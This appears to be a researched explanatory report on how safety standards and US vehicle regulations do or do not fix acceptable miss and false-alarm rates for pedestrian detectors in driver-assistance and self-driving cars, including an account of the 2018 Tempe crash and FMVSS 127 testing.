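# Specifying the acceptable accuracy of object detectors in safety-critical driving systems

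## Object detectors in cars and the errors they make

An object detector is a model that takes a sensor frame, such as a single camera image, and returns boxes around the objects it finds. Each box has a class, such as pedestrian or car, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors in driver-assistance functions like automatic emergency braking, and developers of self-driving cars rely on them to locate other road users. Most detectors are neural networks that engineers train on large collections of labelled images instead of programming rule by rule.

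Detectors make two basic errors. A miss, or false negative, is a real object for which the detector returns no matching box. A false alarm, or false positive, is a box that matches no real object. Both can hurt people. A car may hit a pedestrian its detector missed, or it may brake hard for a false alarm and be hit from behind. So before such a system goes on the road, somebody has to write a requirement that limits how often each error may happen. They then have to show that the detector meets the requirement, and that meeting it makes the vehicle safe enough.

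### From a camera frame to the brakes

A car whose camera delivers ten frames a second moves 1.4 m between frames at 50 km/h. In the simplest designs, the detector processes each frame without using earlier ones. For one frame, it might output a single detection of a pedestrian, with a score of 0.83 and a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high near the right-hand kerb.

The next stage, the tracker, links boxes from successive frames that seem to belong to the same object. It outputs a track for each object, which records its position, speed, heading and history. Because the track persists, the tracker can keep following an object through a frame or two in which the detector returned no box for it. Many trackers also require several boxes in a row before they report a new object, which removes one-frame false alarms but delays the reporting of real ones. A prediction stage then extends each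 track into the future, and a planner compares the predicted paths with the car's own intended path. If they cross, the planner slows, steers or brakes the car.

The planner works from a list of objects, not from the image. In Autoware, an open-source software stack for automated driving, each entry in this list has a class, a shape and predicted paths. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the possible errors in such a list into state errors (a road user's speed is too low), existence errors (a road user is missing) and classification errors (a pedestrian is listed as a cyclist). Autoware also gives its planner the locations of obstacles without linking them to objects. A car with a second input like this may stop for a person its detector missed, so the same detector can be good enough for one car but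 not another.

Driver-assistance systems can be simpler. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. The software sends the brake signal only if the detection passes both checks. SMIRK's hazard analysis covers missed pedestrians and ghost braking, where the car brakes for a pedestrian who is not there. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe error, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

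How often either error happens depends heavily on where the car drives. Engineers call the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they design a system its operational design domain (ODD). SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow and covers only rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Error rates from that setting can't be used to predict error rates on a city street at night.

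### Counting hits and errors

To count a detector's errors, evaluators compare its output with the ground truth, which is a set of boxes that human annotators have drawn around the real objects in test images. Predicted boxes rarely fit the true ones exactly, so evaluators need a rule for what counts as a match. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and a common minimum for a match is 0.5. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the side. The shared width is 30 pixels and the combined width is 50, so the IoU is 0.6 and the boxes match. If the predicted box sits 15 pixels to the side, the IoU drops to 25/55, or about 0.45, and the detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm.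 A second box on a person who already has a matching one also counts as a false alarm.

Now take five test images with ten pedestrians in them. The detector returns nine boxes, with scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.71, 0.62, 0.44 and 0.35. The boxes at 0.78 and 0.35 match nobody, and the other seven each match a different pedestrian. The confidence threshold is the score above which the system passes a box on. With two different thresholds the count comes out like this:

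| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes passed on | 9 | 7 |
| Hits | 7 | 6 |
| Misses | 3 | 4 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 |
| Recall (hits / real pedestrians) | 7/10 = 70% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Miss rate (misses / real pedestrians) | 30% | 40% |
| Precision (hits / boxes passed on) | 7/9 = 78% | 6/7 = 86% |
| False positives per image (FPPI) | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

Both columns show the same detector with only the threshold changed. This changes the operating point, which is the pair of miss and false-alarm rates that the car gets. A recall figure reported without its threshold and false alarms leaves out most of the information.

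False alarms are counted as false positives per image (FPPI) because a rate would require the number of times the detector correctly reported nothing, and an image has no definite number of empty places where a box could have been. This is why Borg and colleagues chose FPPI for SMIRK. The figure is easy to underestimate, since at ten frames a second an FPPI of 0.2 means two false alarms every second before the tracker filters them.

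Researchers who compare detectors usually want one number covering all thresholds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. In the example it is about 0.66, because precision stays high up to a recall of 0.7 and no box matches the last three pedestrians. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over the classes. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) explains that some authors compute mAP at an IoU limit of 0.5 and others average it over limits from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter, so two mAP figures may not be comparable. Pedestrian benchmarks usually use the log-average miss rate (LAMR) instead. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate it by taking the miss rate at nine FPPI values between 0.01 and 1, averaging the logarithms, and converting back.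 The leading detectors they list scored roughly 9% to 11% on CityPersons, a benchmark of street scenes. Both mAP and LAMR combine results from many thresholds, but a car uses only one threshold at any moment.

The threshold matters far more on real data than in the toy example. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 annotated pedestrians from 31 European cities. The best, a pedestrian-specific model named Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% of them with the threshold at zero, 5.6% at 0.25 and 10.8% at 0.75. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector without extra training on pedestrians, missed 5.5% at zero and 51.3% at 0.75. Scores from different models are not on a common scale, so a threshold of 0.75 is stricter for some models than for others. Even 1.2% is about 2,300 annotated people, and a threshold of zero is unsuitable for a real car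 because it accepts every box the model produces.

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian, or demand zero errors

Conventional software starts from a specification that engineers can check the code against, such as a rule that the brake lights come on whenever the driver presses the brake pedal. Nobody can write such a specification for a pedestrian detector, because its input is a grid of numbers, about 361,000 pixels per image from SMIRK's modest camera, and nobody can write down which of the possible grids contain a pedestrian. The word "pedestrian" is also hard to define. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" would be closer to the actual intent. Taken literally, the dictionary definition excludes someone in a wheelchair, and it does not settle how to classify a person walking beside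 a bicycle.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that training images are not a specification, and their reasons seem sound. A specification covers every input, including those nobody has thought of, while a training set covers only its own examples. The set may contain few dangerous cases because those are rare, and it can become outdated as the world changes after the car is sold. By the paper's weighted count, about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, cannot be used without a specification.

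A developer can still specify how often the detector may be wrong under stated conditions. No known detector would meet a requirement of zero misses and zero false detections, and no finite test could confirm that one did. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors and tested them on a set that included 348 clearly visible pedestrians within roughly 22 m of the car, the distance they allow for emergency braking at 30 km/h. They set the threshold at 0.01, so that almost any box would count as a detection, but seven of the detectors still missed one pedestrian each, a miss rate of 0.29%. The other 37 missed nobody, but a test on 348 people does not establish a rate of zero for everyone the car will meet. A detector could also avoid all misses by putting boxes everywhere, but a car using it would never set off.

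### The Tempe crash

A low miss rate would not be enough either, as a death in Arizona shows. On the night of 18 March 2018 Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB for short, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The software combined radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras, and it had registered her early:

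| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
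| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors kept returning her position, but whenever the software changed her class, it discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving sideways. It then predicted her path from the typical behaviour of the new class, assuming that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane and that objects in the class "other" would stay where they were. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after classifying her as a pedestrian in several consecutive frames, and it never classified her as one.

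Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 108 m from the point of impact 5.6 seconds before the collision, and steady braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped it in time. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m remained, but stopping from that speed at its braking limit of 7 m/s² would have taken nearly 27 m. The software did not brake at that point either, because Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, out of concern that false alarms would cause needless extreme ones. This precaution against false alarms used up most of the time left to respond to a real hazard that had been recognised late, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

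NTSB also found that the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road, and it criticised Uber's safety culture at length. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then replayed the sensor data through a newer version, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. That version also contained other changes, so the replay cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

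The measures above would score this case differently depending on what counts as a match. If a match requires only a box in the right place, the system found the pedestrian for more than five seconds and recall looks excellent. If it also requires the right class, the system missed her in every frame and raised repeated false alarms for vehicles and bicycles. Neither score shows that the changes of class disabled the prediction. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) cite the Tempe crash as a reason to write requirements that span frames, for example that every new object must get a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. They acknowledge that this may be too strict and offer a looser version in which the class must be right in four frames out of five.

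### Which errors, how many, and on whose word

Where a detector misses an object matters as much as how long it misses it. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety-weighted measure for perception, describes a car approaching an intersection while its perception system misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one figure, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the system finds most of the other objects. The same miss on a parked car 80 m away would barely matter. Wrong detections and missed objects also need separate limits. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detectors, starts from a limit on wrong detections and concludes that a safety argument also needs a minimum share of real cars whose detections reach the motion planner.

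A usable requirement therefore has to state how many errors of each kind are acceptable, at what distances, in what conditions and for how many consecutive frames. Someone also has to justify these figures. The team that trains the detector can measure its errors but may not know how they will affect the tracker, the planner and the brakes. The carmaker knows the vehicle but often buys the detector from a supplier. It is also not obvious that either of them should decide how much risk people on the road should have to bear.

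## What safety standards say about component performance

Five safety standards that carmakers already follow are relevant to limiting a detector's errors, but none prescribes a detection rate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes four of them: ISO 26262 on faults, ISO 21448 on functions that perform too poorly, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI, and ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standards describe how a developer should choose and justify limits, but give little help in deriving the detector's acceptable error rate from the vehicle's risk.

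### Faults and integrity levels in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as failed chips and programming mistakes. Engineers first rate each hazardous event for the whole vehicle. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive), exposure from E1 (the situation is very rare) to E4 (it is common), and controllability from C1 (people can easily prevent the harm) to C3 (they mostly cannot). Together, the three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. Events that fall below A are rated QM, for quality management, which means ordinary quality processes are enough.

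*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) prints the full table of combinations, in which the level depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A driverless city car that fails to brake for pedestrians would rate S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D. With an attentive driver who could normally brake in time, controllability drops to C2 and the level to ASIL C.

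An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component. It can't be converted into a share of pedestrians that a detector has to find, and ISO 26262 often doesn't cover a missed pedestrian at all. If the camera and processor work and the software runs exactly the network that the engineers trained, nothing has malfunctioned when the network returns no box for a person in a dark coat. ISO 26262 takes the intended function as safe and covers departures from it. The scope statement of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, currently a draft for the next edition, excludes "the nominal performance of E/E systems", where E/E stands for electrical and electronic.

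Writing detection into the specification, so that every miss counts as a departure from it, would not get around this problem, according to *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Its example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with a distance error of at most 1 m. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find, but intensive testing of a perception system will always turn up more. The standard allows for chance only in random hardware failures.

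A low rating can also mislead. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go when it is unsafe. They rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. But they also rated it S2 and C2, and ISO 21448 requires an evaluation of the remaining risk for hazards with those ratings. In their table, S2 and C2 give QM only if exposure is E1 or E2, so the QM rating depends on the situation being rare. A buyer therefore cannot infer from a detector's QM rating how often it misses people.

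### From hazard to target in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers cases where a detector works as built but still misses someone. ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or a component's inadequate technical capability. A risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", so measurements of a detector cannot settle whether its risk is unreasonable.

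According to the standard, an insufficiency can lead to harm when a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it and the component produces a wrong output. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the weak perception is the insufficiency. Depending on the car's design, one component's wrong output may cause the hazardous behaviour alone or only in combination with errors elsewhere. The limit on a camera's false alarms can therefore be looser if a radar must confirm its detections than if the camera triggers the brakes by itself.

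Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct the steps that lead from a hazard to a number, using the standard's example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. With invented traffic figures, the steps look like this:

1. *Hazard.* Unintended braking can cause a collision from behind. Drivers cannot generally control this and it is not harmless, so the developer has to pursue it.
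2. *Acceptance criterion.* This is the vehicle-level criterion for the absence of unreasonable risk. In the example, the system may not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's vehicles cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 such collisions, the limit is one unintended braking per 2 million km. The developer can add a safety factor to make it stricter.
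3. *Validation target.* This is a value that the developer uses to argue that the system meets the criterion. For a road test in which no unintended braking may occur, the required distance is −ln(α) divided by the permitted rate, where α is the accepted probability that a system just over the limit passes by luck. With α at 5%, the test fleet has to drive about 6 million km.
4. *Performance target.* This is a numerical limit on an error or success rate of one component, such as how often a camera may report a vehicle that does not exist.

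Betschinske and colleagues point out that the criterion in the second step is stricter than it needs to be, because it equates unintended braking with a crash and most unintended braking does not end in one. The criterion is also generous to the system, because it credits emergency braking with more benefit than it brings. Emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause. The developer also has to repeat the steps for every hazardous behaviour, since a limit on unintended braking does not limit how often the system misses pedestrians.

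The performance target is the number the detector team needs, and ISO 21448 is weakest here. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* notes that the standard uses "performance target" for system elements without defining it, although it defines the acceptance criterion and the validation target. A carmaker and a supplier could therefore agree on a target of 99% while one counts single frames and the other counts pedestrians, and the standard's definitions would not settle which is right.

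The standard also gives little guidance on deriving the performance target from the acceptance criterion. Werling and colleagues write that for Level 3 and above it suggests breaking the vehicle's risk limit down to component performance but "stays vague on how to accomplish that". They are promoting their own framework, but the criticism seems fair. The most concrete help is a worked example in Annex C, which is informative and therefore not binding. It divides the acceptable rate of collisions with undetected objects by the rate at which the car meets objects in its path. To use invented figures again, if the criterion allows one such collision per 100 million km and the car meets an object every 100 km, it may detect the object too late in one of every million encounters. The example assumes a single environment, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality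 Analysis* observes, so it gives no guidance on a detector that performs well in sunshine and badly in rain.

Developers of driver assistance systems can often avoid specifying how accurate the detector must be. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system in which a simple limit on steering force prevents movements that the driver could not correct, and the driver handles the rest. The developer can then set a limit for the whole vehicle, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, and use road tests to show that the vehicle meets it. This no longer works once the driver is allowed to look away, and safety then depends much more on the perception system.

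### Four principles for the acceptable risk

All of this depends on the acceptance criterion, and ISO 21448 lets the developer choose the principle behind it, within the limits of the law. Betschinske and colleagues list the four that the standard names. They can lead to very different limits. Suppose that human drivers in a city cause 4 deaths per billion km and that an older driverless taxi service there causes 2. A company wants to launch a new service:

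| Principle | Rule | What the developer must know | Limit, in deaths per billion km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth | Cost and effect of further safety measures | No fixed number; 1.5 if an affordable extra sensor would achieve it |
| No worse than existing systems (GAMAB, from the French) | Be at least as safe as a comparable system already in use | Safety record of that system | 2 |
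| Positive risk balance | Cause less harm overall than human drivers | Human crash statistics, and the harm the system prevents and causes | Just under 4 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Add very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics and each person's exposure | 1 for a passenger who rides 10,000 km a year |

The last row is based on the rate of endogenous deaths, which are those from causes inside the body, such as disease. This rate is lowest among older children. Railway engineers, who used this principle before carmakers did, customarily put the rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and let a new technical system add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people. For someone who travels 10,000 km a year, the limit is 1 death per billion km. For a passenger who rides only 2,000 km a year, it is 5 deaths per billion km, which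 is higher than the rate for human drivers in the example. The principle protects each person equally, but the limit per kilometre depends on how much people use the service.

The limit set by GAMAB depends on which existing system the new one is compared with. If the older taxi service did not exist, the new one would be compared with human drivers and the limit would double to 4. Descriptions of the rule also differ in strictness. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) translates it as "generally at least as good as", while *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as requiring the new system to be safer than existing ones.

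Positive risk balance has attracted the most attention for automated driving, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*. It is easy to explain to the public, but because it compares totals, it can hide who bears the risk. In the example, human drivers would cause 40 deaths over 10 billion km. A driverless service that prevented 30 of those deaths and caused 15 new ones would lower the total to 25. The balance would be positive even if all 15 new victims were pedestrians in dark clothing whom a human driver would have seen.

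ALARP avoids the comparison with human drivers but requires the developer to know how much each further measure would reduce the risk. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) found that ISO 26262 provides a way to judge this for faults, but left estimating the risk from functional insufficiencies to future research. One reason it gives is that automated cars may drive differently from people, so human driving data may not describe the situations they encounter. The same doubt applies to any criterion derived from human crash statistics.

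Developers may also use a principle that is not on the list. Betschinske and colleagues know of only one, "effectively no fleet incidents", under which the developer expects practically no incident in the whole fleet. If the new taxis drove 10 billion km over their lifetime, even one expected death would correspond to 0.1 per billion km, and the limit would have to be lower still. The limits in this example therefore differ by a factor of about 40, and if nothing else in the calculation changes, so does the number of dangerous misses the detector may make.

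To compare a vehicle with any of these limits, the developer has to estimate its total risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes the usual calculation. For every scenario in the ODD, the developer multiplies its frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then adds up the results.

### Requirements for AI components in ISO/PAS 8800

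ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in December 2024 and adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It does not set a required detection rate. According to its introduction, detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk are not possible because AI has so many uses and changes so fast. The document concentrates instead on how to build a safety argument for each project.

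ISO/PAS 8800 places duties on the team that develops the detector, and Hawkins (2025) lists them in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. For example, if the detector must find 99% of pedestrians within 40 m, the team has to trace that requirement to something outside the detector, such as the vehicle team's requirement that the car be able to stop for a pedestrian, or to a known cause of errors, such as low sun. The team also has to justify why meeting the requirement would be enough, which means defending both the 99% and the 40 m.

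The third duty is to report requirements that the detector meets only in part. If it finds 99% of pedestrians by day but only 93% on rainy nights, the team must tell the people developing the rest of the vehicle, who can then add a radar, lower the speed in rain, or take rainy nights out of the ODD. The team therefore needs test results for each condition, because a single average over all conditions could easily reach the target and hide the shortfall on rainy nights.

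ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on metrics and thresholds and another on the role of quantitative targets, but its list of typical performance metrics is in an informative annex. The developer chooses the measure and the limit. Hawkins gives an example in which stop signs must be correctly detected in 95% of frames, but that figure does not come from ISO/PAS 8800.

A more serious objection, from Werling and colleagues, is that hazard and risk analysis lie outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, so its process starts after somebody has turned the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. Developers are supposed to do that under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, and ISO 21448 is vague about the method. A detector team can therefore follow all three documents and produce well-organised evidence that its detector meets an error rate that nobody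 has properly derived from the risk limit.

### Safety cases in UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, whose current edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated context. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), "safe" in UL 4600 means that the remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so the developer also decides what safe means. However, the standard strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, which makes it harder to accept many small risks one at a time without noticing their total.

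UL 4600 comes closer than the other standards to specifying a detector's error rates. Hoss and colleagues examined the draft that went to a vote and found that it required developers who claim acceptable perception performance to supply at least the false negative and false positive rates as evidence. But the draft did not state how high either rate may be or how to conduct the tests.

The standard also requires developers to use safety performance indicators to keep checking their claims once the vehicle is in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator compares a metric with a threshold, and if the metric crosses the threshold, a claim in the safety case is false. For instance, a developer might claim that the camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the lidar detects within 30 m. If the fleet later records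 3 misses in 1,000, the developer has to revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

This is a leading indicator, which can reveal a problem before an accident. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely only on lagging indicators, which count events such as collisions after they have happened. This rule is sensible for detectors because serious accidents are so rare that a fleet could operate for a long time with a poor detector before accident figures revealed the problem. However, the indicator depends on the accuracy of its reference, so a pedestrian missed by both camera and lidar would not be counted.

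ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), is a technical specification that covers systems at Level 3 and at Level 4, where no human needs to take over within the operational design domain (ODD). It has a clause on defining risk acceptance criteria, but it presents the quantitative criteria and the calculation of collision rates as "example solutions" and puts the details in an informative annex. A developer who copies a number from these examples would still have to justify it for their own vehicle.

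The guidance is loose even on the amount of testing. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 under which a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a current Level 2 system, which the driver supervises constantly. They object that the distance would be too long to drive if developers calculated it for higher levels of automation by the same method as for Level 2. The draft's suggestion is feasible, but it is not derived from the acceptable risk.

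### Editions in force and revisions under way

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force in December 2026. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October, so voting runs into January 2027. That draft still excludes nominal performance, which suggests that the next edition will not set detection rates either. ISO 21448 remains in its first edition, from 2022. ISO's entry for the standard shows that a successor reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, so a definition of "performance target" could still be added. UL 4600 is in its third edition, from March 2023.

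ISO has already marked the two newest documents for revision, ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. In October it registered the first two parts of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a full international standard. Part 1 will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will contain general requirements that apply to any AI technology and any use. Requirements this general are unlikely to include a miss rate for pedestrians, though later parts on machine learning could be more specific.

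The project most relevant to the acceptable accuracy of a detector is ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, which began on 2 June 2026. It is to become a technical report, which informs readers but contains no requirements. The report may help developers agree on how to measure a detector's accuracy, but they will still have to choose the acceptable level themselves.

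## What vehicle regulations measure instead of detector accuracy

The ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Vehicle regulations are binding, but they do not set detection rates for pedestrians either. To check emergency braking, testers drive the finished car towards a mannequin and see whether it stops in time, but they never inspect the detector's boxes or scores. The detector only has to be good enough for the car to pass with its other sensors, software and brakes. Rules for automated driving are broader, describing how safely the vehicle must drive and leaving the manufacturer to show that it does.

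### Pedestrian tests in the United States

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 makes automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, issued it in May 2024. The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, part of the federal government's online code of regulations, contains six pedestrian scenarios:

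| Mannequin | Car speed (km/h) | Mannequin speed (km/h) | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult crossing from the right, a quarter of the way across the car's front at impact | 10–60 | 5 | day |
| Adult crossing from the right, halfway across at impact | 10–60 | 5 | day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left, halfway across at impact | 10–60 | 8 | day |
| Child stepping out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 | 5 | day |
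| Adult standing in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 | 0 | day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car in the same direction | 10–65 | 5 | day and dark |

The tester may pick any speed within the range, and the car must not touch the mannequin. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, and dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. Testers do the dark tests with low beams and again with high beams.

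The geometry of each scenario limits how late the detector can find the mannequin, although the standard does not state a deadline. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group that opposes parts of the rule, simulated the child scenario and found that in one version the car has to respond within 0.35 seconds, or three frames at ten frames a second. If the software waits for five frames before it reports a new object, the car would hit the child mannequin even if the detector found it in every frame.

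The tests leave out much of ordinary driving. They don't cover rain, fog, or light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that includes dusk and most lamp-lit streets. A child appears only in the daylight tests. No scenario includes a cyclist, a wheelchair user or a person pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe.

### Two tests for false alarms

FMVSS 127 also has two false-activation tests, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce. Neither test contains anything that looks like a person, so a car whose detector often mistakes postboxes for pedestrians could pass both.

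Manufacturers argued that the strict rule on contact would make this worse, because if a car fails for a single touch, engineers will make the system brake earlier and on weaker evidence, and more cars will be hit from behind. They asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), estimating that allowing such contact would cause one death a year and 3 serious, 31 moderate and 2,192 minor injuries. It called the predicted rise in false alarms speculative because nobody had supplied data on it.

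But NHTSA had no such data either. Its cost-benefit analysis assumed that false alarms would stay as frequent as in the current fleet. The agency expects the rule's benefits to be 17 to 21 times its costs, so they would probably still exceed the costs even if rear-end collisions rose noticeably. Still, the manufacturers' concern about incentives is reasonable, because the rule tests misses in six scenarios and false alarms in two, and the easiest way to miss fewer pedestrians is to lower the confidence threshold. NHTSA replies that it can investigate cars that brake for nothing and have them recalled, as it has done before, but this protects the public only after the cars are on the road.

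### How many failures the rule allows

A car has to pass every run. Manufacturers asked for some tolerance, such as accepting five passes out of seven, as NHTSA's consumer rating programme does. They pointed out that results vary with cloud cover, dust, tyre wear and road temperature, which alone can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 m. They also noted that the federal standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts.

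NHTSA refused. It explained that the brake standard allows several attempts because human test drivers need a few stops to get the best out of the brakes, while in FMVSS 127 the car or a robot applies them. Some other sources of variation, such as the condition of the track, stay the same between runs, so repeating a run would not average them out. The arithmetic also supports NHTSA's decision, because a car that hit the mannequin in 20% of its runs would pass a five-out-of-seven rule about 85% of the time but would complete seven runs without contact only 21% of the time.

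FMVSS 127 does not state how many runs NHTSA will carry out. The Alliance complained that the agency could keep testing a car until it failed once. A car that fails 1% of its runs has a 95% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 37% chance of passing a hundred. The failure rate allowed in practice therefore depends on how many runs NHTSA carries out.

### The deadline may move to 2031

Manufacturers have to comply from 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years. This is still a proposal, although the press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes it as an extension. The public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment.

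In 2024 NHTSA argued that the rule was achievable because one car in its 2023 tests already avoided nearly all contact and the technology was improving quickly. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for the data on false alarms that was missing in 2024.

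Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. The Alliance has challenged the whole standard in court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule, and that the case was still on hold in April 2026.

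### UN Regulation No. 152 and Euro NCAP

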